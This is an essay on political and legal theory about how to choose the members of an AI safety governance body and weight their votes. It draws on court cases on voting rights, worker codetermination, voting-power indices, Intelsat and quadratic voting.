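People usually vote as members of a community, regardless of how a particular decision affects them. A citizen who has never owned a farm can still vote in an election that is mainly about farm subsidies. Basing the vote on membership explains why tourists have no vote, and it avoids redrawing the electorate for each question. But it requires an account of what makes someone a member.

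Miller thinks the answer depends on trust. Voters have to listen to their opponents, compromise with them and accept defeat, and he expects them to do so mainly where they share an identity, as the people of a nation often do. Sarah Song, another political theorist, thinks that solidarity can come from a shared history, culture or values, and that it leads people to try to understand one another instead of voting only in their own interest. She concludes that the electorate should have the same boundaries as the state, partly because the state also protects the equal rights that voters need.

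Rainer Bauböck, who writes about citizenship and migration, relies less on feeling. He thinks membership belongs to people whose freedom and well-being depend in the long run on how a community governs itself. Emigrants may keep that connection with their country for decades. For a city, residence is enough, so he would let foreign residents vote in local elections. He also gives the other principles a role. People whom a decision affects should have their interests considered, people whom it coerces should have equal protection and a chance to contest it, and lasting members should have the vote.

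*Evans v. Cornman*, a 1970 case discussed in the *Holt* opinions, is a good test of these ideas. Local officials in Maryland decided that people living on the grounds of the National Institutes of Health, a federal medical research agency, were not residents of the state and so could not vote in it. The Court ruled that they could. The census counted them as Marylanders, they were subject to Maryland's income, petrol and sales taxes, and they were as interested in the state's elections as their neighbours outside the grounds.

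These are facts about the residents' circumstances, and the quoted reasoning does not mention a shared identity. That reasoning fits Bauböck's view better than Miller's. A newcomer who disliked Maryland and planned to avoid the neighbours would have had the same claim to a vote.

Brennan thought the people of Holt were just as closely connected to Tuscaloosa. Rehnquist replied that Maryland's rule had shut people out of nearly every election, from the presidency to the school board, while Holt's residents lacked only the city vote. Like Rehnquist, a designer of an AI safety body could compare the votes each group already has elsewhere, and would then worry less about excluding a firm that sits on several standards committees than about excluding a group with no vote in any institution that affects the decision.

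Solidarity is a weak basis for choosing that body's members. Insurers, developers and hospital patients have never formed one community, so a test of shared identity would not admit them together. Some theorists also expect trust to grow after people have had to decide things as equals. If they are right, excluding groups because they lack solidarity makes it harder for them to develop it.

Lasting membership is a more useful ground because it suggests that a standing seat should go to a group with a permanent interest in AI safety, rather than to whichever firm has the most at stake in this month's release. But the community will usually be a country. A test of national membership would have excluded Copenhagen's residents because they did not belong to Sweden, however long they expected to live across the water from its reactors.

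### Owning the land or paying the bill

A shareholder normally votes because she owns part of the company. Public bodies sometimes copy this arrangement, and the Supreme Court approved an example in 1973 in Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District. The opinions (reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter, 1973) show why people who pay for a body might control it and what can go wrong when they do.

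The district stored and distributed water for farms on 193,000 acres of California. According to FindLaw's copy of the judgment, only 77 people lived there, 18 of them children, and four companies farmed 85% of the land. Only landowners, including companies and people who lived elsewhere, could vote for the district's directors, with one vote for every $100 of assessed land value. The largest company, J. G. Boswell, had 37,825 votes, and some small owners had one each.

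Rehnquist wrote for the majority here too, and again the vote was six to three. He held that the usual rule of one person, one vote did not apply, because the district had a narrow purpose and its work affected landowners far more than anyone else. The district ran no schools, roads or police. The landowners also paid for everything. For one project, they owed $13.26 an acre, so Boswell had to pay $817,685, while three small owners with less than four acres between them paid a total of $46.

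Rehnquist also had a more practical argument. The district existed only because landowners joined it. It raised money by placing a claim on their land, and they might never have agreed to this without control over the spending.

Tenant farmers also sued, since they could end up paying the district's costs through their rent. The Court allowed California to exclude them, partly because a big landowner could have created short leases for loyal employees to gain extra votes. An AI developer could similarly gain votes by creating affiliated companies if each had its own vote. The Court also rejected residents' argument that they should have a vote because the district's activities affected them. Rehnquist noted that farmers pass the cost of water on to shoppers in distant cities, and he refused to treat such indirect effects as grounds for a vote.

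Justice William Douglas, dissenting, described how the district's decisions had affected residents. During the 1969 flood, the district could have tried to divert water into Buena Vista Lake, as it had in the past. Its directors voted 6–4 to set the idea aside because, Douglas wrote, Boswell leased farmland in the Buena Vista basin and the water would have interfered with the next season's crops. The flood covered 88,000 of the district's acres. The home of Ellison, one of the residents who had sued, stood 15½ feet below the high-water mark. Douglas added that Boswell's hold on the board was so secure that the district had held no election since 1947.

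The majority treated flood control as incidental to storing water. But the case for giving votes to those who pay depends on the decision being about what they pay for. Boswell's share of the bill was a fair measure of its interest in a new canal but a poor measure of who should decide where to send a flood, because the harm from that decision fell on people's homes and was not part of the bill. Boswell also stood to gain from land outside the district, which its vote count did not reflect.

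An AI safety body funded by developers' fees would make the same two kinds of decision. Developers could fairly ask for votes on its budget, for instance on whether to buy more computing power for tests. The decision about the 60-day delay resembles the one about the flood, since the bank customers would suffer much of the harm if the developer's fix failed, and they pay the body nothing. Rehnquist's practical argument has some force for a voluntary body, which needs firms to join, but none where the law requires them to join.

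In *Ball v. James* (1981), the US Supreme Court took the exception much further. The Salt River District in Arizona had begun as an irrigation scheme for farmers, but by then its territory included much of metropolitan Phoenix and almost half the state's population. About 40% of its water went to uses other than farming. It had also become one of the state's largest electricity suppliers and earned 98% of its income that way. Landowners still held all the votes, mostly in proportion to their acreage.

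The Court upheld the system by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that the electricity customers were in the same position as the customers of any business and had put up no capital. The district could not levy general property or sales taxes or "enact any laws governing the conduct of citizens". Stewart also noted that the group suing was poorly defined, since some residents of the district bought power from a private company and 15% of the district's electricity went to customers outside it.

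Justice Byron White had joined the majority in *Salyer*, but he dissented here. Profits from electricity had covered about 83% of the cost of the water system over ten years. A private utility in Arizona needed a public commission to approve its prices, but this district set its own. White argued that landowners were therefore getting a "free ride" from customers who had no vote and no regulator to complain to. He did not insist on equal votes. He noted that an earlier case had left room for giving the most affected people more influence, and that the Court had skipped that option and accepted total exclusion.

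*Ball* makes it hard to believe that these votes were ever really based on payment, because the electricity customers would then have had most of them. The majority protected the risk that landowners had taken by putting up their land as security. Developers take a similar risk with their investors' money, but they take it in their own businesses rather than in the safety body. Their position is closer to that of people who invest heavily in a factory, which has never entitled anyone to a vote on the factory inspectorate.

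Stewart's test for a narrow body is more useful. If developers funded a shared laboratory to test models at their request, it would resemble the water district, and they could reasonably run it. But a body that can hold back a model for 60 days makes rules that govern other people's conduct, and by the majority's reasoning, owners should not hold that kind of power alone.

Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority because the Arizona legislature could intervene and had already done so. In 1976 it added four directors to the existing ten and gave every landowner one equal vote in choosing them. This gave small householders more influence relative to big farms, but people who rented their homes still could not vote.

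### Votes for firms

Companies voted in the Tulare district, and the residents who sued did not object to that. Business votes are rarer in ordinary local government. The best-known example is the City of London, the capital's financial district, where fewer than 10,000 people live and more than half a million work. Britain abolished business votes in its other local elections in 1969, and in 2002 an Act of Parliament extended the City's business vote to more kinds of organisation.

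A firm with premises in the City appoints people to vote rather than voting itself. It appoints one voter for every five workers until it has ten voters, and then one more for every further 50 workers. A bank with 1,000 workers in the City therefore appoints 29. The voters cast secret ballots, so the bank cannot check whether they followed its wishes.

The formula counts the bank's workers, regardless of how much property the bank owns or what it pays in local tax. The best defence of it is that these workers spend their days under the City's police and planning rules but have no vote there as residents. On this view, the business vote is a rough answer to the complaint in Holt. Its weakness is that the employer chooses the voters. A bank's cleaners count towards its number of votes, but the bank decides whether cleaners or directors cast them.

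A seat for "business" on a safety body would raise the same problem. If the seat is meant to represent everyone in a firm who works with AI, management should not fill it alone. If it is meant to represent the firm's commercial interests, management is the natural choice, but then the number of workers is no reason for a larger vote.

### Workers in the boardroom

German company law goes further and gives workers a vote whether or not they own shares. A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the managers. Under a system called codetermination, workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in companies with more than 2,000.

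Employees hold half the seats but have less power than shareholders, because the chair may cast an extra vote if a vote is tied twice. The two sides should agree on a chair by a two-thirds majority, but if they cannot, the shareholders' representatives choose one. So the shareholders win a deadlock as long as they stay united. Only the coal and steel industry breaks ties differently, using a neutral member under rules that date from 1951.

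Economists used to worry that owners would invest less if workers had seats on the board, for fear that the workers would take the returns as higher wages. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using a German reform. From August 1994, new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of the seats, but older ones still did. The economists compared corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after it. To allow for the difference in age, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not cover.

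The corporations with worker seats had more capital and outsourced less of their work. They paid comparable workers no more, and the study found no clear effect on profits. The fear that worker seats reduce investment looks mistaken, at least for small corporations where workers hold a third of the seats.

Workers gained little elsewhere too. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that introduced worker representation in firms with at least 150 employees. The law did not change how many workers quit, and it improved their jobs slightly at most. Participants described representation mainly as a way to share information. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence and found effects that were mostly zero or small and positive. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little authority.

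These studies measured wages, jobs and investment. They did not measure whether worker votes made a company's products safer for outsiders, and workers may well share the owners' wish to sell a product quickly. Judging by the studies' evidence on minority seats, a safety body could probably give a third of its votes to people outside the industry without deterring investment, but those people should expect to gain more information than influence over decisions. If the body split its seats equally between developers and everybody else, whoever chose the chair could decide the 60-day case.

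### A case for keeping outsiders out

William Chan, who leads a Cambridge course on AI and democratic values (Cambridge Advance Online, *Dr William Chan*), has used several of these grounds to defend companies that refuse outsiders an equal say. His 2026 article, *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, responds to calls for the public to help design AI products and to sit on the committees that oversee them inside a firm. Such committees have included OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and an external advisory council that Google set up and soon closed.

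Chan begins with a dilemma for campaigners. If they want outsiders to have only some influence, their demand is too modest to be called democracy, because companies already allow this when they invite members of the public to test products before release. If they want outsiders to have the same authority as employees, they have to show that outsiders qualify as members.

He thinks that outsiders meet only one of four possible tests, which is that a company's decisions affect them. They lack solidarity with the firm, while employees share its culture and many of its interests. They are also not subject to its authority, whereas employees must follow orders or risk their careers. If a state made people report their health through an AI tool each week and prosecuted those who refused, people would have a strong claim to a say in that tool. Somebody who chooses to use a company's product has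 no such claim.

The last test is whether including outsiders would do some good. Chan doubts that outsiders need equal power for that. People can learn about AI without a seat on a committee, and members of a group with little in common may vote for their separate interests. Theorists who expect larger groups to make better decisions usually assume that the members are reasonably competent or have experts to guide them. Companies can also already collect outside opinions and let their own experts sort them.

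Many arrangements are possible between a product trial and full equality, such as a third of the seats or a veto over one kind of decision, so the dilemma is less sharp than it looks. White made the same point against the majority in *Ball*. An outsider who could block a model's release until an independent test was complete would have real power without becoming an equal member of the firm.

The test of solidarity also gives the wrong result for safety, because employees who share a firm's culture may listen to one another well and still underrate a danger to strangers. Chan wants workers to have more power over their managers, partly because employees who press for ethical AI are in a weak position. He cites a report that big technology companies had dismissed many of them. But he accepts that a democratic workforce might put innovation ahead of safety, and that its unanimous support would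 then make a bad practice look more legitimate. His remedy is outside control by a democratic state.

Chan does not extend the argument from a company's internal committee to a body that makes rules for a whole industry, and it would not work there. Employees of one firm share a workplace and an employer. On an industry body, a developer's staff have no more in common with their rivals than with a hospital that uses both firms' models. The developers do share an interest in lighter rules, but if that counted as solidarity, the body would be selecting members for the interest that makes capture likely.

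Subjection also differs between a firm and an industry body. A firm's managers can give orders only to its employees, so employees have the stronger claim to a vote on an internal committee. An industry body gives orders to every developer, including new ones that had no part in founding it. Those developers have a good claim to a hearing, a right of appeal and perhaps some votes on how the rules apply to them. But the employees of the largest developer have no special authority over the other developers, and Chan's argument doesn't give them any.

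A company can also claim some freedom to run its own affairs, which supports leaving its committees to its own people. Chan gives this freedom limited weight even inside the firm. The freedom does not support letting a group of companies decide how much danger the public should accept from the whole industry, because that decision is not an internal company matter.

The remaining case is the democratic state, where Chan thinks the boundary problem does little harm because the voters are already its citizens. That is true when a legislature passes an AI law, but it helps less when the legislature hands the decisions to seven commissioners, because not every citizen can sit on the commission and the law has to specify who will.

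## How many votes each party should have

A law that seats several groups on a safety body also has to set how much each group's vote counts. One vote per group is simple, but the result depends on how the law sorts people into groups. For example, deployers would have two votes if hospitals and software firms sat separately, and one if they sat together. In *Ball*, Justice White did not say how much extra influence the most affected people should have.

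### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power "should be proportional to individual stakes". Like Arrhenius, they measure a person's stake by how much the options differ for that person. Someone with no stake gets no vote, so the same rule decides who votes and how much each vote counts. When everyone has about the same stake, which they think is roughly true of national elections, everyone gets an equal vote.

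Defenders of giving people votes in proportion to their stakes argue that this shows equal respect, since equal votes let people who hardly care about a decision overrule people whose lives it will change. They also appeal to autonomy. Nobody else votes on what you think or where you live, because only you have a serious stake in it, and proportional votes extend that idea to shared decisions. Their third argument is a mathematical result that is easy to derive.

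A governance body choosing between releasing a model now and delaying it could give each person a number of votes equal to the size of their gain or loss from release compared with delay. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the votes for release equal the total gains, and the votes against equal the total losses. Release therefore wins exactly when the total gains are larger than the total losses.

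Suppose that 100 people would gain 1 unit each from release and 10 people would lose 20 each:

| | People | Effect on each | Equal votes | Votes equal to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For release | 100 | +1 | 100 | 100 |
| Against release | 10 | −20 | 10 | 200 |

Release wins by 100 to 10 with equal votes, even though it leaves the 110 people 100 units worse off in total. With weighted votes, it loses by 200 to 100. Weighting doesn't always let the small group win. If each of the 10 stood to lose only 5 units, they would have 50 votes between them and release would win.

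Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own version also gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. They transform each person's interests with a function that rises more slowly the better off the person is. Each person's number of votes equals the difference between the function's values under the two options. The proof is otherwise the same.

Weighting also avoids an old problem with majority voting. With three options and equal votes, majority preferences can form a cycle. One majority prefers immediate release to release for hospitals only, another prefers hospitals only to a 60-day delay, and a third prefers the delay to immediate release. This cannot happen when votes equal stakes, because each option has one total and the higher total always wins. But the body has to set the weights separately for every pair of options. A developer might have a great deal at stake between release and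 a permanent ban but very little between a 60-day delay and a 65-day one.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that adding up everyone's stakes can't replace a vote, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. For example, anyone can see that the new model matters to a hospital, but only the hospital can say whether it wants the better tool more than it fears for its records. The argument is less convincing for the developer, whose preference is clear without a vote.

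### Who measures the stakes

The proof assumes that the votes match the real stakes. If people report their own stakes, the 100 people in the example could each claim a gain of 3 units and win by 300 to 200. People would have a reason to lie while the body was setting the weights, even though, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey note, nobody benefits from voting insincerely once the weights are fixed. A developer could submit a forecast of lost sales that few outsiders could check, while the bank customers whom the model might harm could submit nothing, because they don't know which of them it would harm.

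Stakes also change from one decision to the next. People who live beside a data centre have no more at stake than anyone else in a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons, but far more in a rule about running the centre's backup generators. Fixed weights would be wrong for at least one of these decisions, but if the weights were reset each time, parties would argue over them before every vote. As with membership, a body could compromise by fixing the weights in advance for each class of decision, such as budgets and releases.

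Wealth causes a different problem, because financial losses are the easiest to measure. Suppose a delay would cost a developer's 100,000 shareholders $500 each, or $50 million in total, while an immediate release would cost 10,000 bank customers $3,000 each, or $30 million in total. If votes were proportional to financial losses, the shareholders would outvote the customers.

But suppose also that each shareholder has $200,000 and each customer $10,000. A common way to account for this is to measure well-being by the logarithm of wealth, so that a loss matters according to the share of a person's wealth it takes. Each shareholder then loses 0.0025 units and each customer 0.36. The totals are about 250 for the shareholders and 3,570 for the customers, so the customers would now have 14 times as many votes as the shareholders.

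Brighouse and Fleurbaey would reject counting stakes in dollars, because they define stakes by how well people's lives go. They point out that property qualifications for voting once rested on a crude version of their principle, which held that only taxpayers had anything at stake. The version that favours the badly off could give poor people extra votes, on top of any they get because a dollar is worth more to them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave open whether that would be a good remedy for an unequal society. Angell and Huseby, two political theorists who compared several ways to weight votes, accept weighting by relative stakes but reject extra votes for the badly off. Their simpler rule is better for a safety body, because the body would have to judge what a decision would do to people, not how deserving of help they are.

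Some critics object to any unequal weights. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes two philosophers, Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson, who hold that people who live together as equals must have an equal say. If your vote counts twice as much as mine, you seem to have power over me. But the paper argues that weights based on different stakes need not make people unequal in this way. This is plausible if the weights change with the issue, so that each of us sometimes has the larger vote. It is much less plausible for a body that always gives developers the most votes.

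### A vote that never counted

Even if votes are measured perfectly, a party may have less influence than its share of the votes suggests. CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council* records that from 1958, in the Council of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the EU, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of these 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg had 5.9% of the votes but could never change the result on such a proposal, because its vote would matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, and their votes always added up to an even number.

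The problem was the quota, the number of votes needed to pass a decision. If nine votes had been enough, Luxembourg would have settled any dispute in which France and West Germany opposed the other three countries, since each side would have had eight. Under the actual rules, Luxembourg had some power over proposals that didn't come from the Commission, because those needed four countries as well as 12 votes, and Luxembourg could be the fourth. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to 3.4%, but its power over Commission proposals rose. The four largest countries now had 40 votes between them, and a proposal needed 41, so Luxembourg could provide the missing vote.

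Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a party's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power. They would still match votes, not power, to stakes, because their proof concerns votes and because the difference becomes small in large electorates. But a safety body with five voting groups is a very small electorate. Their proof also depends on decisions being made by bare majority, and many bodies require more than that for important decisions.

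The Banzhaf index measures how much power each party has to change the result of a vote. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in 1965 to show that three of the six members of a county board in New York could never affect a result. A party is decisive in a winning combination of yes votes if the combination would lose without it. A party's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all parties.

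Suppose the body in the 60-day case gives developers 40 votes, deployers 25, the public 15, insurers 10 and host communities 10. These numbers are only for illustration. Each group casts all its votes the same way, and the motion to delay the release needs 51 votes.

The four groups other than developers can vote yes or no in 16 combinations. Developers are decisive when the other groups cast between 11 and 50 yes votes, which happens in 12 of those combinations. In three of the remaining four, the motion fails even with developers' support, because no other group votes yes, only insurers do, or only host communities do. In the last, all four groups vote yes and pass the motion without developers, with 60 votes.

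Deployers are decisive if the other yes votes come to between 26 and 50. This happens when the supporters are:

- developers alone (40)
- developers and insurers (50)
- developers and host communities (50)
- the public, insurers and host communities (35).

The public is also decisive four times. It joins the same combinations as deployers do, except that the last one includes deployers instead of the public and has 45 votes. Insurers are decisive twice, when they join developers and host communities, or deployers, the public and host communities. Host communities are also decisive twice, when they join developers and insurers, or deployers, the public and insurers.

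The same count for a quota of 67 gives the right-hand side of this table:

| | Votes | Times decisive at 51 | Power at 51 | Times decisive at 67 | Power at 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 12 | 50% | 8 | 40% |
| Deployers | 25 | 4 | 16.7% | 6 | 30% |
| Public | 15 | 4 | 16.7% | 2 | 10% |
| Insurers | 10 | 2 | 8.3% | 2 | 10% |
| Host communities | 10 | 2 | 8.3% | 2 | 10% |

With a quota of 51 votes, deployers have 10 more votes than the public but no more power. With a quota of 67, they have three times as much power as the public, because developers and deployers together have 65 votes and need only one more group. At that quota, the public has no more power with 15 votes than it would with 10.

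The index unrealistically treats every combination as equally likely. Deployers that depend on a developer's models may usually vote with it. If the two groups always voted together, their 65 votes would decide every vote at a quota of 51, and the other three groups would be as powerless as Luxembourg. The index is still useful for checking what a set of rules makes possible, but a designer also needs to consider which groups are likely to vote together.

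### Quotas, vetoes and caps

Raising the quota to 67 gives developers a veto, since everyone else together has only 60 votes. Yet their share of power in the table falls from 50% to 40%, because a higher quota makes it harder for anyone to pass a motion. Of the 32 possible combinations of the five groups, 14 can pass a motion at a quota of 51, and developers are essential to 12 of them. At 67, only eight can, and developers are essential to all of them. Anyone worried about a veto should therefore check how many of the winning combinations a party is essential to, because the index alone may not show it.

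The veto helps developers only if the rules let them release a model unless the body objects. If they need the body's permission instead, any groups with a combined 34 votes could block it. Deployers and any one of the smaller groups would have enough votes, as would the public, insurers and host communities together.

A high quota can also become harder to reach as a body grows. In *Power, Connected Coalitions, and Efficiency*, Hosli examined the EU Council before its enlargement and found that adding members would probably strengthen its bias toward the status quo unless the Council lowered the quota. Before a safety body adds seats for neglected groups, it should check whether the larger membership can still approve a delay.

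Capping the developers' votes would stop them from vetoing a delay alone, but they could still block one with the support of any other group. Suppose that the body limits developers to 33 votes and shares out their other seven, so that deployers have 28, the public 17, and insurers and host communities 11 each. These four groups together have exactly the 67 votes needed to pass a delay without the developers, so they must all agree. If host communities side with developers, perhaps because the data centre employs local people, the other three groups have only 56 votes and the delay fails.

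As a side effect, it gives developers and deployers 30.4% of the power each on a repeat of the Banzhaf count, and the other three groups 13% each. If the seven votes were simply removed and the quota stayed at 67, the other groups would still have only 60 votes, so the developers would keep their veto.

Lowering the quota to 51 would do more. With the capped votes, the four groups could then lose either insurers or host communities and still order a delay. But developers and deployers, with 61 votes between them, could also pass a motion against everyone else's wishes. A body could require fewer votes to delay a release than to end a delay early.

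### Votes for use and investment

Many organisations avoid measuring stakes by counting something already in their records. The best-known model in proposals for AI is Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it distributed votes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs as well as the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.)

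Intelsat based votes on how much each member used its satellite system, which it at first estimated from international telephone traffic. The founders also counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

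The United States could win any simple-majority vote alone, so the other members' 39.9% gave them no voting power in those decisions. The founders therefore listed 14 kinds of important decision that needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The three non-European allies could then supply the votes, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it.

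This is a clever rule for a project that needs to get satellites into orbit. A safety body would need to be careful about copying it, because a requirement that weakens with time rewards waiting. If a release needed extra votes only for the first 60 days, a developer could wait 60 days without fixing the model.

In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The first agreement also required them to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40% regardless of use. Substantive decisions on the new board generally needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could still have blocked them. The permanent agreement prevented this by also letting a proposal pass if all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they held.

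Forethought argues that Intelsat shows how a leading country can keep control of a technology while giving its allies real influence, but does not claim that an international project to build AGI would be a good idea. In a later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought tentatively favours such a project and proposes allocating votes by investment. The United States would own 52% of the project. Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would own 15% between them. Countries that agree not to train their own frontier models would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes.

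Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders, including the United States, would hold 67% of the votes, so they could narrowly pass a major decision without outside support if they all agreed.

Non-voting shares could let the United States reach a two-thirds majority alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project left their shares out when it counted votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. The only remaining check would be the founders' separate consent, which the draft treaty at the end of the note omits. A treaty would have to specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares or only of those that carry votes.

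These weights mostly reflect bargaining power. The United States gets a majority because it would otherwise go ahead without the others, and Forethought concedes that such a small club is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Accepting this may be necessary to get any agreement, but it is no reason to think that Americans have 52% of what is at stake.

Allocating votes by use is somewhat better than allocating them by investment, because people who rely on a system suffer when it fails. But it gives no votes to people who are harmed by a model they don't use, such as the bank customers in the 60-day case. It also gives the heaviest users more votes as they become more dependent on the model, and so more reluctant to switch it off. Some bodies avoid measuring anything by giving each interest group an equal chamber or, in electricity regulation, each sector a fixed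 weight.

### Letting voters show how much they care

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has done most to promote, is designed to get people to reveal how much they have at stake. Voters receive or buy credits and spend them on votes. Casting *n* votes costs *n*² credits, so one vote costs one credit, two cost four, and three cost nine.

Requiring *v*² credits for *v* votes can make votes proportional to stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey want, without anyone having to measure the stakes. Suppose that each extra vote has a small chance *p* of changing the result, and that the result is worth *u* credits to you. Then *v* votes bring an expected benefit of *puv*, and the benefit minus the credits spent is greatest when *v* equals *pu*/2. If *p* is the same for everybody, a person who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. If every vote instead required the same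 number of credits, the person who cared most would keep buying until the credits ran out.

If the credits cost money, wealthier voters can again appear to have more at stake than they do, because a developer can spend $10,000 more easily than a nurse can. Most practical schemes therefore give everyone the same number of credits to divide among several issues. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used such a scheme in 2019 to rank spending bills.

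*Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* proposes that each person's opinion should have equal weight in decisions on several public issues at once. Equal credits rest on this idea. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would similarly give each person the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect her, but each extra vote on an issue would not take more credits than the last.

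Both schemes weigh each person's concerns only against her other concerns, not against anyone else's. A person with one trivial interest in the body's work could use all her credits on it, while someone gravely threatened by five decisions would have to divide hers among them. Angell and Huseby reject Goodin and Tanasoca's criterion and hold that the number of votes a person gets on one decision should not depend on how many she gets on others. I expect the difference to matter most for disadvantaged people, who tend to have more than one thing at risk.

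Firms could also gain votes by splitting up. A developer with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but four affiliates with 25 credits each can buy five apiece, or 20 altogether. Real allies can do the same without creating affiliates, by agreeing to spread their spending. The proof also fails in a body with five voting groups, because each group knows that its votes may well decide the result, and the chance *p* differs a great deal from one group to the next. Quadratic voting would be more useful for asking a few thousand members of the public which dangers worry them most than for deciding a release among five organised groups.

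### Weights in recent work on AI

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a formula designed for AI that weights the views of seven groups: democratic institutions, civil society, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. Each group proposes how much each of the dangers that language models pose to democracy should count. The weighted result feeds into a severity score between 0 and 1. A committee could require changes to a system that scores above 0.6 and temporarily suspend deployment of one that scores above 0.8.

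A group's weight depends on its expertise, on how severely AI affects it, and on how well its views fit a model of past incidents. The formula adds these together and then takes an exponential, so small differences in the sum become large differences in weight. For affected communities, the multiplier on impact can be as high as 2. At that multiplier, if impact runs from 0 to 1, a community that persuades the body to raise its impact score from 0.5 to 1 would multiply its weight relative to every other group by 2.7. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule, whose main weakness is that it rewards exaggeration, the same change would only double the community's votes. The formula therefore rewards exaggeration more than their rule does.

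The other two ingredients, expertise and fit with the record of past incidents, are also doubtful. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue against giving experts extra votes where interests conflict, because knowing how a system works doesn't entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests. They would let experts influence the result by persuading voters. Weighting votes by fit with past incidents may also reduce the influence of groups that fear something unprecedented, which is the kind of danger a safety body most needs to hear about.

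When the groups disagree sharply, Sahoo and Chhawacharia would first have them explain their differences and test how much the weights affect the result. If they still disagree, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails. The weights therefore apply when the groups more or less agree, but not in the conflicts where they would make the most difference. In the 60-day case, patients and bank customers are both affected and want opposite things. A rule that follows the most protective assessment would probably favour delay, so the patients would lose without anyone comparing the two groups' stakes.

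Sahoo and Chhawacharia also promise civil society a veto over high-risk systems, but their detailed procedure gives it only a right to petition for a review. The committee must then reconsider, and the deployer must show that it has reduced the risk. This right is useful, but it cannot block a decision. They acknowledge that they have no clear method for choosing legitimate community representatives, and they list capture by well-funded groups among the open problems. They plan to test the score on past cases such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

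Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, start from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They identify stages of AI development that involve such decisions, including whether to build a system, what data to use, how to label the data and what to train the system to aim for. At each stage, formal tests can show whether a method of combining preferences has a particular fault. This approach is more precise than a general call for participation, and it shows that people may have a large stake in one stage and none in the next.

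However, the tests cannot determine the weights. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always responds in the right direction when a voter changes their mind. The 100-to-10 vote at the start of this section passes all three tests but still picks the option that does twice as much harm as good.

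Bachmann and colleagues recognise that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages. They think people should settle these weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts, but they set the question aside to concentrate on combining preferences. Somebody would still have to choose the council's members and voting rules, so Whelan's regress applies to the council too.

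Intelsat's founders dealt with a similar difficulty by accepting provisional voting weights and a duty to renegotiate them. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States took control early and gave up some of it later. A safety body could likewise start with voting weights that expire after a few years. This arrangement would be harder to reach if the leading developers expected their lead to grow before the renegotiation.

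## Stakeholder delegates or independent members

Some people would leave a safety body's decisions to independent members, who have no tie to the regulated firms and vote on their own judgement, much as judges and central bankers do. Developers, hospitals, insurers and residents could all give evidence, but none of them would choose a member or tell one how to vote. Since no group would have a vote, the body wouldn't need to decide how much each group's vote should count.

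On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the year's best-known plan, an American standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would at first share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

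Independent experts would hold most of the seats on the board Hassabis proposes, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Industry, government and the open-source community would also have delegates, but these would represent people who build or regulate AI. Axios mentions no delegates for people who use AI, insure it or live beside its data centres.

### Expertise, bargaining and speed

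People who want independent members usually argue that safety judgements need expertise, that delegates bargain for their own side, and that a board of delegates would be too slow.

Expertise clearly matters. Suppose the model in the 60-day case broke into a computer in 3 of every 1,000 trials, and that after the developer's fix it completes 300 trials without a break-in. Even if the fix did nothing, 300 clean trials in a row would happen about 41% of the time. The testers would need about 1,000 clean trials to bring that chance below 5%. A delegate who didn't know this might think the fix had worked and vote for release on very weak evidence.

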